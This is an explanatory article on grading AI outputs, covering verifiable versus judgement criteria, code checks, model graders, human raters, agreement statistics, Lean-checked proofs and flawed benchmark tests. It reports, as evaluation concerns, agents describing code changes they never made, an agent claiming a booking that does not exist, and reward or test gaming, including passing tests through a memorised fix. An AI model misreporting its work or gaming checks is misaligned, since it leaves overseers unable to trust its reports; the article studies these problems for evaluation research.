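# Human judgement and automated graders in AI evaluation: which criteria a program can check, and how programs, models and people share the rest

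## What it means to grade an AI system's output

Grading an AI system's output means deciding whether, or how well, it meets a set of conditions. Developers grade outputs to compare models and to catch faults before release. Increasingly, they also grade outputs to train models, because a grade can serve as the reward from which a model learns. A single task usually has several conditions, and they can't all be checked with the same kind of test.

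Take a bug fix. A website lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and an engineer hands the problem to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps. The agent changes the code and writes a note explaining the fix to whoever must approve it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company behind the Claude models, uses the coding half of this task as a worked example. Each separate condition that the work must meet is a *criterion*, and a reasonable list for the whole job might look like this:

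| Criterion | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The site refuses a login with an empty password | A test that attempts the login |
| Everything that worked before still works | The project's existing tests |
| The security log records the blocked attempt | A program that reads the log |
| Another engineer could maintain the new code | A reader who knows the codebase |
| The note describes the changes the agent really made | A reader who compares the note with the code |
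| The note makes the cause of the bug clear | A reader |

The criteria for the login, the existing tests and the log entry are *verifiable criteria*, because a fixed procedure can settle them from stated facts, without interpretation. Whether the code is maintainable and the note is clear are *judgement criteria*, because applying them takes interpretation, a weighing of degrees or a value judgement.

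A program can check only roughly whether the note matches the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checked 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a description) from five coding agents. It combined three clues: whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the agent had altered the kinds of file that the description mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. It marked 1.7% of the descriptions as clear mismatches, and 2.1% of those for bug fixes. The 1.7% is a rough figure, because when two of the researchers read 600 descriptions, agreeing closely with each other, the program caught only 55% of the mismatches they found. About a quarter of its alarms were false, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on those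 same readings. The most common fault among the mismatches that people classified was a claim of changes the agent had never made, and recognising that reliably still takes a reader.

### Verifiable criteria inside mixed tasks

Much of the field nonetheless applies the word "verifiable" to whole tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who build tests of AI agents, advises them to reject any task with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) divides the training tasks for a model of images and text into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. Neither label fits the bug fix, because calling it verifiable would leave the note ungraded and calling it non-verifiable would leave the login test unused. The STEP3 scheme also counts general visual questions as verifiable, although another language model decides whether the answers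 are correct.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats verifiability as a property of each criterion and calls tasks like the bug fix "partially verifiable". In its training system, when a criterion calls for a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model copies that value out of the answer and code compares it with the target. A language model judges all the other criteria. The paper rules out asking a model whether an answer correctly places the man in the red hat to the left of the bicycle and then having code confirm that the model replied "true", because the code would only be checking a judgement the model had already made. Reviewers of *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) raised a similar objection, that "checkable via code" is a looser idea than verifiable, and the paper adopted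 a stricter test, which requires a deterministic procedure to certify a stated property of the item.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 mix the two sorts of criterion differently. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) set 100 software tasks and told the task writers to grade by a maintainer's question, "would you merge it?" Deterministic checks alone grade 90 of the tasks, and criteria that need a language model's judgement carry 0.85% of the total weight. The designers kept that share small because they worried that the model's judgement would be biased and unreliable. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the code behaves as it should, but much weaker evidence that a maintainer would be happy to maintain it.

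The 100 tasks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) are everyday errands for an AI assistant, and a language model grades 90 of them. One errand is to pick a restaurant for four people with allergies, a budget and a deadline, and to name the files behind the decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, because an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. Another 331 failed only on naming those files. A reader who saw only the 29% pass rate could wrongly conclude that the assistants usually chose the wrong restaurant.

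### Three kinds of grader, and what each has to go on

A *programmatic check* is code that returns a verdict on an output. Unit tests are a familiar example. Each runs a small part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Other examples are matching an answer against a key and checking a mathematical proof by computer. A well-built check takes little effort to run and returns the same verdict every time, but most of the work goes into writing it. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, practising engineers wrote a median of ten weighted criteria per task and supplied a working solution to prove that the task was possible. A senior engineer then reviewed their work.

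A *model grader*, also called an LLM-as-a-judge or an autograder, is a language model instructed to grade outputs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three lower-priced commercial models grade 5,003 single criteria on essays, chatbot replies and other fairly short texts. The models cost about $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand verdicts and took from 14 minutes to an hour and three-quarters. A newer type of grader, which returns probabilities over the permitted answers without writing an explanation, graded all 5,003 criteria in 29 seconds for six cents in total.

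A *rater* is a person who grades outputs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that grading took 109 minutes, while an expert needed 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. These times are not directly comparable to the time needed to decide one criterion on a short text, because judging a finished piece of professional work is a much bigger job. At an hour each, a thousand comparisons would take one expert about half a year of full-time work. The GDPval experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

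A grader's price matters less if it lacks the evidence to judge the result. An agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore separates the *transcript*, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the agent finished. A programmatic check can query the database, but a model grader that sees only the transcript must rely on the agent's account and any traces of the booking that appear there.

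*OpenComputer* (2026) compared code and a model grader with human graders on 120 tasks in which agents operated ordinary software. The code and the model graded the same completed runs as the humans, using the same checklist as each other. The code read the exact state of each application and matched the human verdict on 113 tasks. The model had to infer that state from partial views of the screen and matched on 95. *OpenComputer* built its tasks to be checked by code, so the result shows the value of better evidence more than any general superiority of programs over models.

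Some newer model graders can gather information missing from the text they receive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that open files, rerun code or search for documents before reaching a verdict. ShellBench's grader, for example, opens the files the agent created or changed. A grader without such tools cannot confirm what a workspace contains, or whether a drug dose in an answer matches current prescribing information, if the text it receives leaves that information out.

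Human raters bring knowledge of people and purposes. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says they notice when the tone is wrong for the audience, or when two quite different answers are both good. It also stresses that human labels are fallible measurements, and that people without the relevant training can miss subtle but dangerous clinical errors. In the bug fix, an engineer is the better judge of the note, but a ten-line script will probably check the log entry better than the engineer, and will do so as well on the five-hundredth submission as on the first.

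Raters and model graders often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. A *hybrid pipeline* divides grading among programs, models and people. *Escalation* means passing a case from a cheaper grader to a more trusted one.

### From word overlap to rewards

Human raters came first, and researchers long treated them as the standard for judging translations and summaries. But raters were slow, so researchers looked for scores that a program could compute from a reference answer. Exact match, common in question answering, gives credit only when the output and the reference answer are the same string, so "It's Canberra" fails if the reference is "Canberra". BLEU (2002), a score for translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. ROUGE (2004), a score for summaries, does roughly the reverse and counts how much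 of the reference's wording appears in the output. A good summary scores badly on both if its wording differs from the reference's.

That was tolerable while systems produced short outputs with fairly predictable wording, but not for chatbots, because good answers to the same question may share hardly a phrase. From 2023, researchers turned to language models as graders. They were encouraged by the first large study of the practice, in which Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another.

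The distinction between verifiable and judgement criteria then became important for training too. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In the version used for the first chatbots, developers collected people's preferences between answers, trained a second model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, named by Lambert and colleagues, replaces the second model with a check, and the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right or the tests pass, and 0 if not. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew wide attention to the method in January 2025. The method worked best for mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that developers no longer had to estimate a hidden reward from noisy preferences, but that right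 answers could be so rare that the model seldom received any reward to learn from. The survey adds that such rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality", and predicts that preference-based training will remain necessary for subjective tasks.

A grading error does more damage in training than in a one-off test. Yu and colleagues observe that a misapplied rubric only adds noise when the answers are fixed, whereas in training any systematic misapplication becomes an incentive. Systematic errors can distort tests too, since a grader that consistently favours long answers would bias a ranking. Rewards that a program can check have the same weakness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, warns that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable": a search system can earn a good word-overlap score with imprecise extracts, because word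 overlap is only a proxy for a good answer.

Developers have since used rewards for work that no program can fully check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, reports that rubric-based rewards consistently improved medical and scientific question answering compared with a single overall score from a model grader. When Yu and colleagues replaced whole-task checks with rewards for each criterion, their model's average over 15 benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The gain was small, but it appeared on all three datasets they tried.

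### Measuring a grader against people

Anyone who relies on a model grader needs to know how often it is wrong, and the usual way to find out is to have people decide some of the same cases. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues sampled 290 decisions, each on one criterion for one submission, and raters decided them again without knowing the grader's verdicts. The raters' majority verdict, or the only verdict where a single person had graded, became the *reference label*, which the test treats as correct. Twelve decisions ended without a reference label. The other 278 form what statisticians would call a *calibration set*, outputs graded by both people and the model grader that can be used to measure the grader's errors.

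| | Raters pass | Raters fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| **Grader fails** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The 12 are *false accepts*: the grader passed work that the reference label fails. The 16 are *false rejects*, where the grader failed work that the reference label passes. *Agreement* is the share of decisions on which the two verdicts coincide:

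(186 + 64) / 278 = 250 / 278 = 89.9%

On its own that number flatters. A useless grader that passed everything would agree with the raters on 202 of the 278 decisions, or 73%, simply because most of the work in the sample was good. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what the two pass rates would produce by chance. The grader passed 198 of 278, a rate of 0.712, and the raters passed 202, a rate of 0.727. If the verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would be "pass" in 0.712 × 0.727 = 0.518 of cases and both "fail" in 0.288 × 0.273 = 0.079. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.596 before rounding. Kappa is the achieved improvement over chance divided by the greatest possible one:

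κ = (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.303 / 0.404 = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score a grader that passes everything would get.

Kappa still combines false accepts and false rejects into one number, although they have different consequences. In training, a false accept rewards bad work. On a benchmark where failing one criterion fails the whole task, a single false reject can fail an attempt that met every criterion. Two measures from medical testing separate these errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes, here 186 / 202 = 92%. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 64 / 76 = 84%, so by the raters' standard the grader passed about one bad output in six.

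These rates describe the sample and may differ across the whole benchmark. Koc and colleagues stratified their sample by type of criterion and by the grader's own verdict, so they set the proportion of passes to fails rather than taking it from ordinary submissions. On safety criteria, the grader had failed 17 of the 101 decisions in the sample, but it fails only 6% across the benchmark. It caught 10 of the 13 real safety failures in the sample, a specificity of 77%. Weighting the passes and fails back to their usual proportions lowers that to about 50%, because missed failures are among the passes and the sample had too few passes. The second figure is very rough because it depends on just three false accepts, but it is the one that applies to the published safety results.

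A grader that is accurate on single criteria may also be less accurate on whole tasks. ShellBench tasks have a median of seven or eight criteria and every one must pass, so one wrong verdict can change the result. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole submissions, but they ran the grader repeatedly on 40 unchanged submissions, and six of them received both a pass and a fail. The *OpenComputer* comparison suggests how errors build up. The model grader agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items and the code on 97.3%, and this gap of five points grew to fifteen on whole tasks.

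## Deciding which criteria a program can settle

The criteria for the bug fix were fairly easy to sort, but a single sentence of a law or company policy can mix the two kinds. In *Not Self-Decidable*, a study of software that checks whether AI agents follow rules, Rhodes (2026) gives the example of a rule that a financial firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. The rule contains two criteria, one about time and one about importance. The test for both is whether a fixed procedure, reading only stated facts, could return the exact answer.

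A program could check the deadline if it had a calendar of business days and knew when the conflict arose and when it was disclosed. If a conflict arises on a Thursday, the weekend doesn't count, so a disclosure on the following Tuesday is in time and one on Wednesday is late. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the clock starts when the conflict arises or when the firm learns of it, but after that the program can check each case without further human judgement.

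"Material" fails the test. Suppose an adviser recommends a company whose shares she owns. Whether her holding is big enough to matter depends on her wealth, the client's situation and the strength of the recommendation, and no field in the firm's records contains the answer. A criterion can be verifiable even if it is tedious to check, as when comparing ten thousand pairs of dates. Recognising that an adviser who owns half the company has a material conflict still takes a little judgement, even though the answer is plain.

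Rhodes uses *over-claiming* to mean treating a judgement criterion as verifiable. For example, code meant to assess materiality may only look for any mention of a conflict, and will clear every disclosure that contains one. The error goes unnoticed because the verdict looks like any other. *Under-claiming* is treating a verifiable criterion as a matter of judgement, such as paying for a language model to compare two dates. This wastes money, but the expense is at least visible on the bill.

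Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that lawmakers give a *rule*, such as "three business days", its content before anyone acts, whereas a court gives a *standard*, such as "material", its content afterwards, when it looks at what somebody did. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. A rule can be crude, such as "disclose every shareholding", and a standard can list a dozen factors for the court to weigh without becoming a rule. Similarly, a detailed grading rubric may still consist entirely of judgement criteria.

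### Why some criteria resist checking

In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) call a task ill-defined if its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective. That definition covers several problems with different remedies.

The most familiar obstacle to checking a criterion with a program is a vague or evaluative word. A short program can confirm that a firm keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but no program can confirm that a disclosure is "adequate" until someone defines the word.

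Other criteria can be met by many different answers. Zhou and Shbita studied models that turn a written description into a sequence diagram, a chart of the messages that pass between the parts of a system. Several different diagrams can be right for one description, so a program that compared each diagram with a stored answer would mark some correct diagrams wrong. A parser can still check that the syntax is valid, and Zhou and Shbita recommend using a parser for syntax and a model grader for logic. They also recommend reporting the scores separately. When they added worked examples to the prompt, one small model's logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58 while its combined score fell.

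A specification can also omit something its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a standard statement in analysis, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Read literally, this is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty but seldom say so. Benchmarks can have the same gap. IFEval uses code to grade whether models obey instructions about format, such as length or required keywords. Zhou and Shbita used it to test a fake model that answered "AAA" to everything. The fake model scored 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model, because "AAA" satisfies some of the format rules and no check required the reply to make sense.

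Sometimes the evidence needed to settle a criterion is missing or not yet available. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, discusses an architect designing a house. Drawings and models predict only part of how a building will turn out. Frank Lloyd Wright presumably didn't intend his roofs to leak, but they often did, and nobody foresaw that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building. With AI agents, the only evidence may be the agent's own report. One rule in Rhodes's study forbids an agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program could easily read the field, but because the agent writes it, its value can't establish whether the customer consented.

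Predictions belong here too. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case, with *statistical* prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. The formula usually did as well or better, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in a 1989 review that Rhodes cites. But a formula that forecasts whether a patient will relapse gives only an estimate, which has to be checked against what later happens. A fixed procedure can therefore predict better than experts without making the criterion verifiable. Meehl's result is also a reason not to assume that a judgement criterion always needs a human judge.

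In other cases the evaluation measures people's preferences. If a developer wants to know which of two replies users like better, a program can count the users' votes or try to predict them, but nothing in the text of the replies could prove the votes wrong. Public policy is even harder to evaluate, because people also disagree about whose preferences should count. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such problems "wicked" and argued that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good to test a policy against.

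Finally, checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Simon points out that the best move in a chess position is well defined, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to work it out, so chess programs maximise an approximate score instead. Programs now play far better than any person, but in most positions they still rely on estimates.

The chess example shows why "hard to check" and "no single right answer" are different complaints. All four combinations occur:

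| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **One right answer** | The total of a column of figures | Whether White can force a win from this position |
| **Many right answers** | A proof of a stated theorem | A house design that will suit the family |

More computing power would help with the chess position but not with the house, where the family may not know what they want until they have lived there. A program can grade a task with endless right answers, as long as it can recognise one.

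Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem was "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way to apply it. He also required the computation to be practicable, the condition that chess fails. But he denied any sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. In his view, problems are ill-structured when people first meet them and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

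### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematical proof is the purest example of a criterion that a program can check, but the preparation still matters. For example, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read it all because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A checker written independently of Lean accepted the full proof in under half an hour.

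The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Automated checks had confirmed that the code compiled, that the proof was valid and that the theorem it proved was exactly the one called "RiemannHypothesis" in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Certification also required that Mathlib's version express the real conjecture, and this part relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the wording. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the intended statement.

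In this case there is very little to read. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. In Mathlib's version, any number at which zeta equals 0 has a real part of ½, leaving aside the number 1 and the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on). Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of Lean for this and the related theorems in the release, and tests what happens when a clause is removed.

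David Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis lacked the clause about 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. Mathematically, zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. If that arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal statement would have been trivially false, according to Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The value is about −0.977, so the slip did no harm, but specialists made it while writing one line about a function they knew extremely well.

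Other statements are much harder to vet. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The post also examines the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

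A misstatement can be tiny. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found errors like these throughout a standard benchmark of 488 competition problems used to test automated provers. For more than half the problems, the formal version differed from the version in words. Often it was easier, and sixteen of the problems were impossible to prove as written. Model graders had missed many errors of this kind. An automated judge approved about 97% of one system's translations into Lean, while people accepted only about 66%.

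In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often Lean translations that compile are also faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They built an agent on GPT-5.2 with tools that included Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the statements, but two model graders accepted only 131 as faithful. Three human reviewers read the other 67 and confirmed 54 as mistranslations, more than a quarter of everything that compiled. One mistranslation stated that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions and is a counterexample. Access to Lean's error messages raised the compile rate by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points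 came from translations that the graders rejected as unfaithful.

Newer models do this much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools. Over 94% of each model's translations compiled, and the grader, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 across the two models. Two recent models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed those 54 and classified only four as mistranslations. Most of the other rejections looked like mistakes by GPT-5.2. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the true error rate could be higher. Even with better models, somebody still has to decide what a theorem was supposed to say.

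### Can a model do the sorting?

A benchmark's author can sort its criteria by hand, but a bank whose AI agents must obey thousands of externally written rules may not have time. A quicker option is to ask a language model which rules a program could check, and Rhodes tested whether this works.

The study used 832 conditions, each a single requirement, and asked four models to label every one as verifiable or as needing judgement. The models were Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Two groups of conditions were meant to be easy: 120 format instructions from IFEval, which are verifiable by design, and 80 from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, which plainly need judgement. On these the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between pairs of 0.92 to 0.99. They agreed much less on the rest:

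| Source of the conditions | Number | Share on which the four models split |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 120 | 0% |
| Artificial rules made for the study | 328 | 23% |
| Rules of a working credit agent | 73 | 33% |
| Guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers | 56 | 52% |
| The EU's AI Act | 175 | 65% |

Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the two regulatory sources combined. The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama labelled 37% of the judgement conditions as verifiable, while GPT-4o labelled 74% of the verifiable ones as needing a judge. Some models gave inconsistent answers. When Rhodes added neutral wording around a disputed condition without changing its meaning, GPT-4o changed its answer 44% of the time, compared with 7% for undisputed conditions.

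The low kappas slightly understate how much the models agree. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions verifiable, and Llama labelled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models seem to have ranked the conditions similarly by how checkable they were, but with very different thresholds. When two graders pass such different shares, kappa can't be high however closely their rankings agree. The similar rankings are of little help to the bank, though, because it needs to know where to set the threshold.

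How cautious a model was depended on the material, so the bank could not simply choose the most cautious one either. GPT-4o over-claimed on only 1% of the judgement conditions in regulatory text. It over-claimed on 71% of those in the credit agent's rules, the highest rate of the four models, and the other three also over-claimed more on these rules. Rhodes suggests that the rules read as if they were mechanical because they mention fields with names like "customer_consent_logged".

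Keeping only the conditions that all four models labelled verifiable helps when the models make different errors. On regulatory text, 97% of those conditions were verifiable, but this method found only about a fifth of all the verifiable conditions. On the agent's rules, where the models shared a bias, the share that were verifiable fell to 83%.

Rhodes therefore proposes testing the check itself instead of relying on the label. The first attempt had a model write code for a condition and compared the code's verdicts with a model judge's. Code that matched the judge more closely on one set of cases also tended to match it more closely on new ones, but close matches were hardly more likely to come from verifiable conditions. The attempt failed because code can imitate a judge consistently even on a question that needs judgement.

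The second attempt drops the judge. A model writes a check that names the facts it needs and a rule for combining them, and the check must then pass four tests:

1. It must do some work of its own, rather than hand the whole question back to the model that reads the record.
2. It must use only facts that the agent cannot write.
3. Its verdict must change when somebody changes a relevant fact.
4. Its verdict must stay the same when somebody rewords the record without changing the facts.

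If a check breaks or lacks a fact, the condition goes to a judge. This list is sensible for anyone who writes programmatic checks, but the results are modest. The procedure accepted 20 of the agent's 73 rules, and 17 of those were truly verifiable. Unanimity alone had accepted 41, of which 34 were verifiable. The error rates, 15% and 17%, are practically the same, and the new procedure automated half as much. A model still reads the facts from the record, and that step can involve a judgement that goes unnoticed. One check depended on whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. The model returned the same reading every time, so repeating the question did not reveal that the answer was a judgement. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of its rule. For example, one of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its check covered one.

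The exact figures may not hold for current models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are old, and one of the Claude models had been retired by the time the paper appeared. Rhodes also tested a newer reasoning model, which over-claimed on 92% of the judgement conditions in the agent's rules, but it had only 14 billion parameters. Recent models have become much better at translating mathematics, so they may well sort rules better too, but nobody has shown whether they do.

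The reference labels are an even bigger weakness. A language model assigned the labels for regulatory text. For the agent's rules, Rhodes used the rule-set's own record of how to grade each rule, and the judgement criteria included 20 rules marked as needing both code and judgement. Without those 20, only four judgement criteria remain, too few for a reliable rate. A person also sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers, and there kappa was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48. But all four models leaned towards caution on these rules, so the claim that models err in opposite directions on regulation depends on the labels a model assigned. The finding that the models disagree is more secure, since measuring disagreement takes no reference labels.

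### Would a precise enough definition settle everything?

An engineer might object that a criterion needs judgement only because nobody has finished defining it. If a material conflict is defined as a holding worth more than $10,000, a program can check for one as easily as it can check the deadline.

A program can apply the new rule, but the rule tests for something different from the original criterion. It misses an adviser who has put her last $9,000 into a friend's company, and it flags a millionaire with $12,000 in a large bank. Kaplow calls such a rule underinclusive in the first case and overinclusive in the second. Whether $10,000 is a good threshold remains a matter of judgement.

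Still, the objection is partly right, because people now make the judgement once instead of for every disclosure. This can save a great deal of work, as with the Riemann proof, where experts vet one short statement and machines can then check any number of attempted proofs, each millions of lines long. When a criterion will apply to thousands of outputs, a slightly crude rule may be well worth having, as long as somebody compares its results with the judgement it replaces.

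Psychiatrists have tried something similar on a large scale, replacing loose descriptions with explicit decision rules and structured interviews to get doctors to agree on diagnoses. Even so, Rhodes notes that in the field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, kappa was only 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three more. Critics also complained that where agreement did improve, the diagnoses did not become more valid.

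In a small experiment on the same idea, Rhodes gave the models longer instructions for sorting conditions, with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The instructions defined "verifiable" more precisely but left the conditions themselves as vague as before, so the experiment tests the objection only indirectly. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA, but stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules.

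Where the models had agreed under the original instructions, they were right 88.8% of the time on regulatory text from the AI Act and FINRA combined. The longer instructions turned a split into agreement on 71 other conditions from these texts, and there the models were right 57.7% of the time. This was a small improvement, since a majority vote under the original instructions had been right on 49.3% of the same 71 conditions. The gap between 88.8% and 57.7% does not show a fall in accuracy, because the second group, which the models had originally split on, was harder.

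The longer instructions didn't help enough to be useful. Answering "verifiable" for all 71 conditions would have been right 74.6% of the time. Of the 30 mistakes under the longer instructions, 29 were under-claims, which means calling a condition unverifiable when a program could check it. The models had mostly learned to agree on sending conditions to a judge. Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, and changed nothing else. The models now agreed on a partly different set of conditions and were right on 75.9% of them. No one could have told from the examples which set would work better.

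## Programmatic checks and what a pass leaves out

Once people decide that a criterion is verifiable, someone has to write the check, which needs evidence, an expected result and a rule for comparing the two. The evidence may be an answer, the behaviour of a submitted program under test, or the state an agent left behind, such as a setting in a saved file. If it is an answer, the code compares it with an answer key, which can also be wrong because people write it.

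A check that is too weak passes bad work. For the bug fix, a test that sends an empty password would pass a site that still lets in anyone whose request omits the password field. A check can also be too strict and fail good work, for example by requiring the message "Password required" when the task never specified any wording. Both faults occur even in checks that experts wrote and reviewed.

### Where code grades better than a model

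Code works best when it can read the facts directly, which is why it beat the model grader in the *OpenComputer* comparison (113 of 120 tasks against 95). The model read the record of the agent's actions, picked the steps most likely to matter for each criterion, and judged from screenshots of those steps, requesting more if needed. But important mistakes were often tiny on screen. An agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells leaves a sheet that looks almost right, but code can detect the mistake by reading each cell's contents from the spreadsheet program.

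To make this possible, an AI agent wrote a set of query commands for each of the 33 applications in the benchmark. Some commands use a browser's debugging interface. Others use an office program's scripting interface, an application's settings database, or the saved file. The agent then tested the commands on the running application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail.

The first versions still contained many errors. The researchers ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks that people had graded, the repairs raised the code's agreement with the human grades from 85.2% to 94.1%, compared with 79% for the model grader. More than half of the code's final lead over the model grader therefore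 came from fixing errors that were found by comparing the code with a language model.

The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. For instance, it can be hard to tell from the saved file alone whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes.

### Tests that reject good work

SWE-bench Verified, whose checks are among the most closely examined in AI evaluation, is a set of 500 programming tasks based on resolved problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, but never sees the tests that check its work. These tests came with the developers' own fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, showing that the fix broke nothing else.

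Developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so they can depend on details that only its author knew. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, it tried to remove such cases by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. Of these tasks, 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description that made success extremely difficult or impossible.

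The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138, was a test that required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one developer's change had fixed three bugs in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

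The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so over-strict tests would be more common there than in the rest of the benchmark. Auditing failures also can't reveal bad work that passed.

Unfair tests also don't lower every model's score equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass tests that a more capable model fails.

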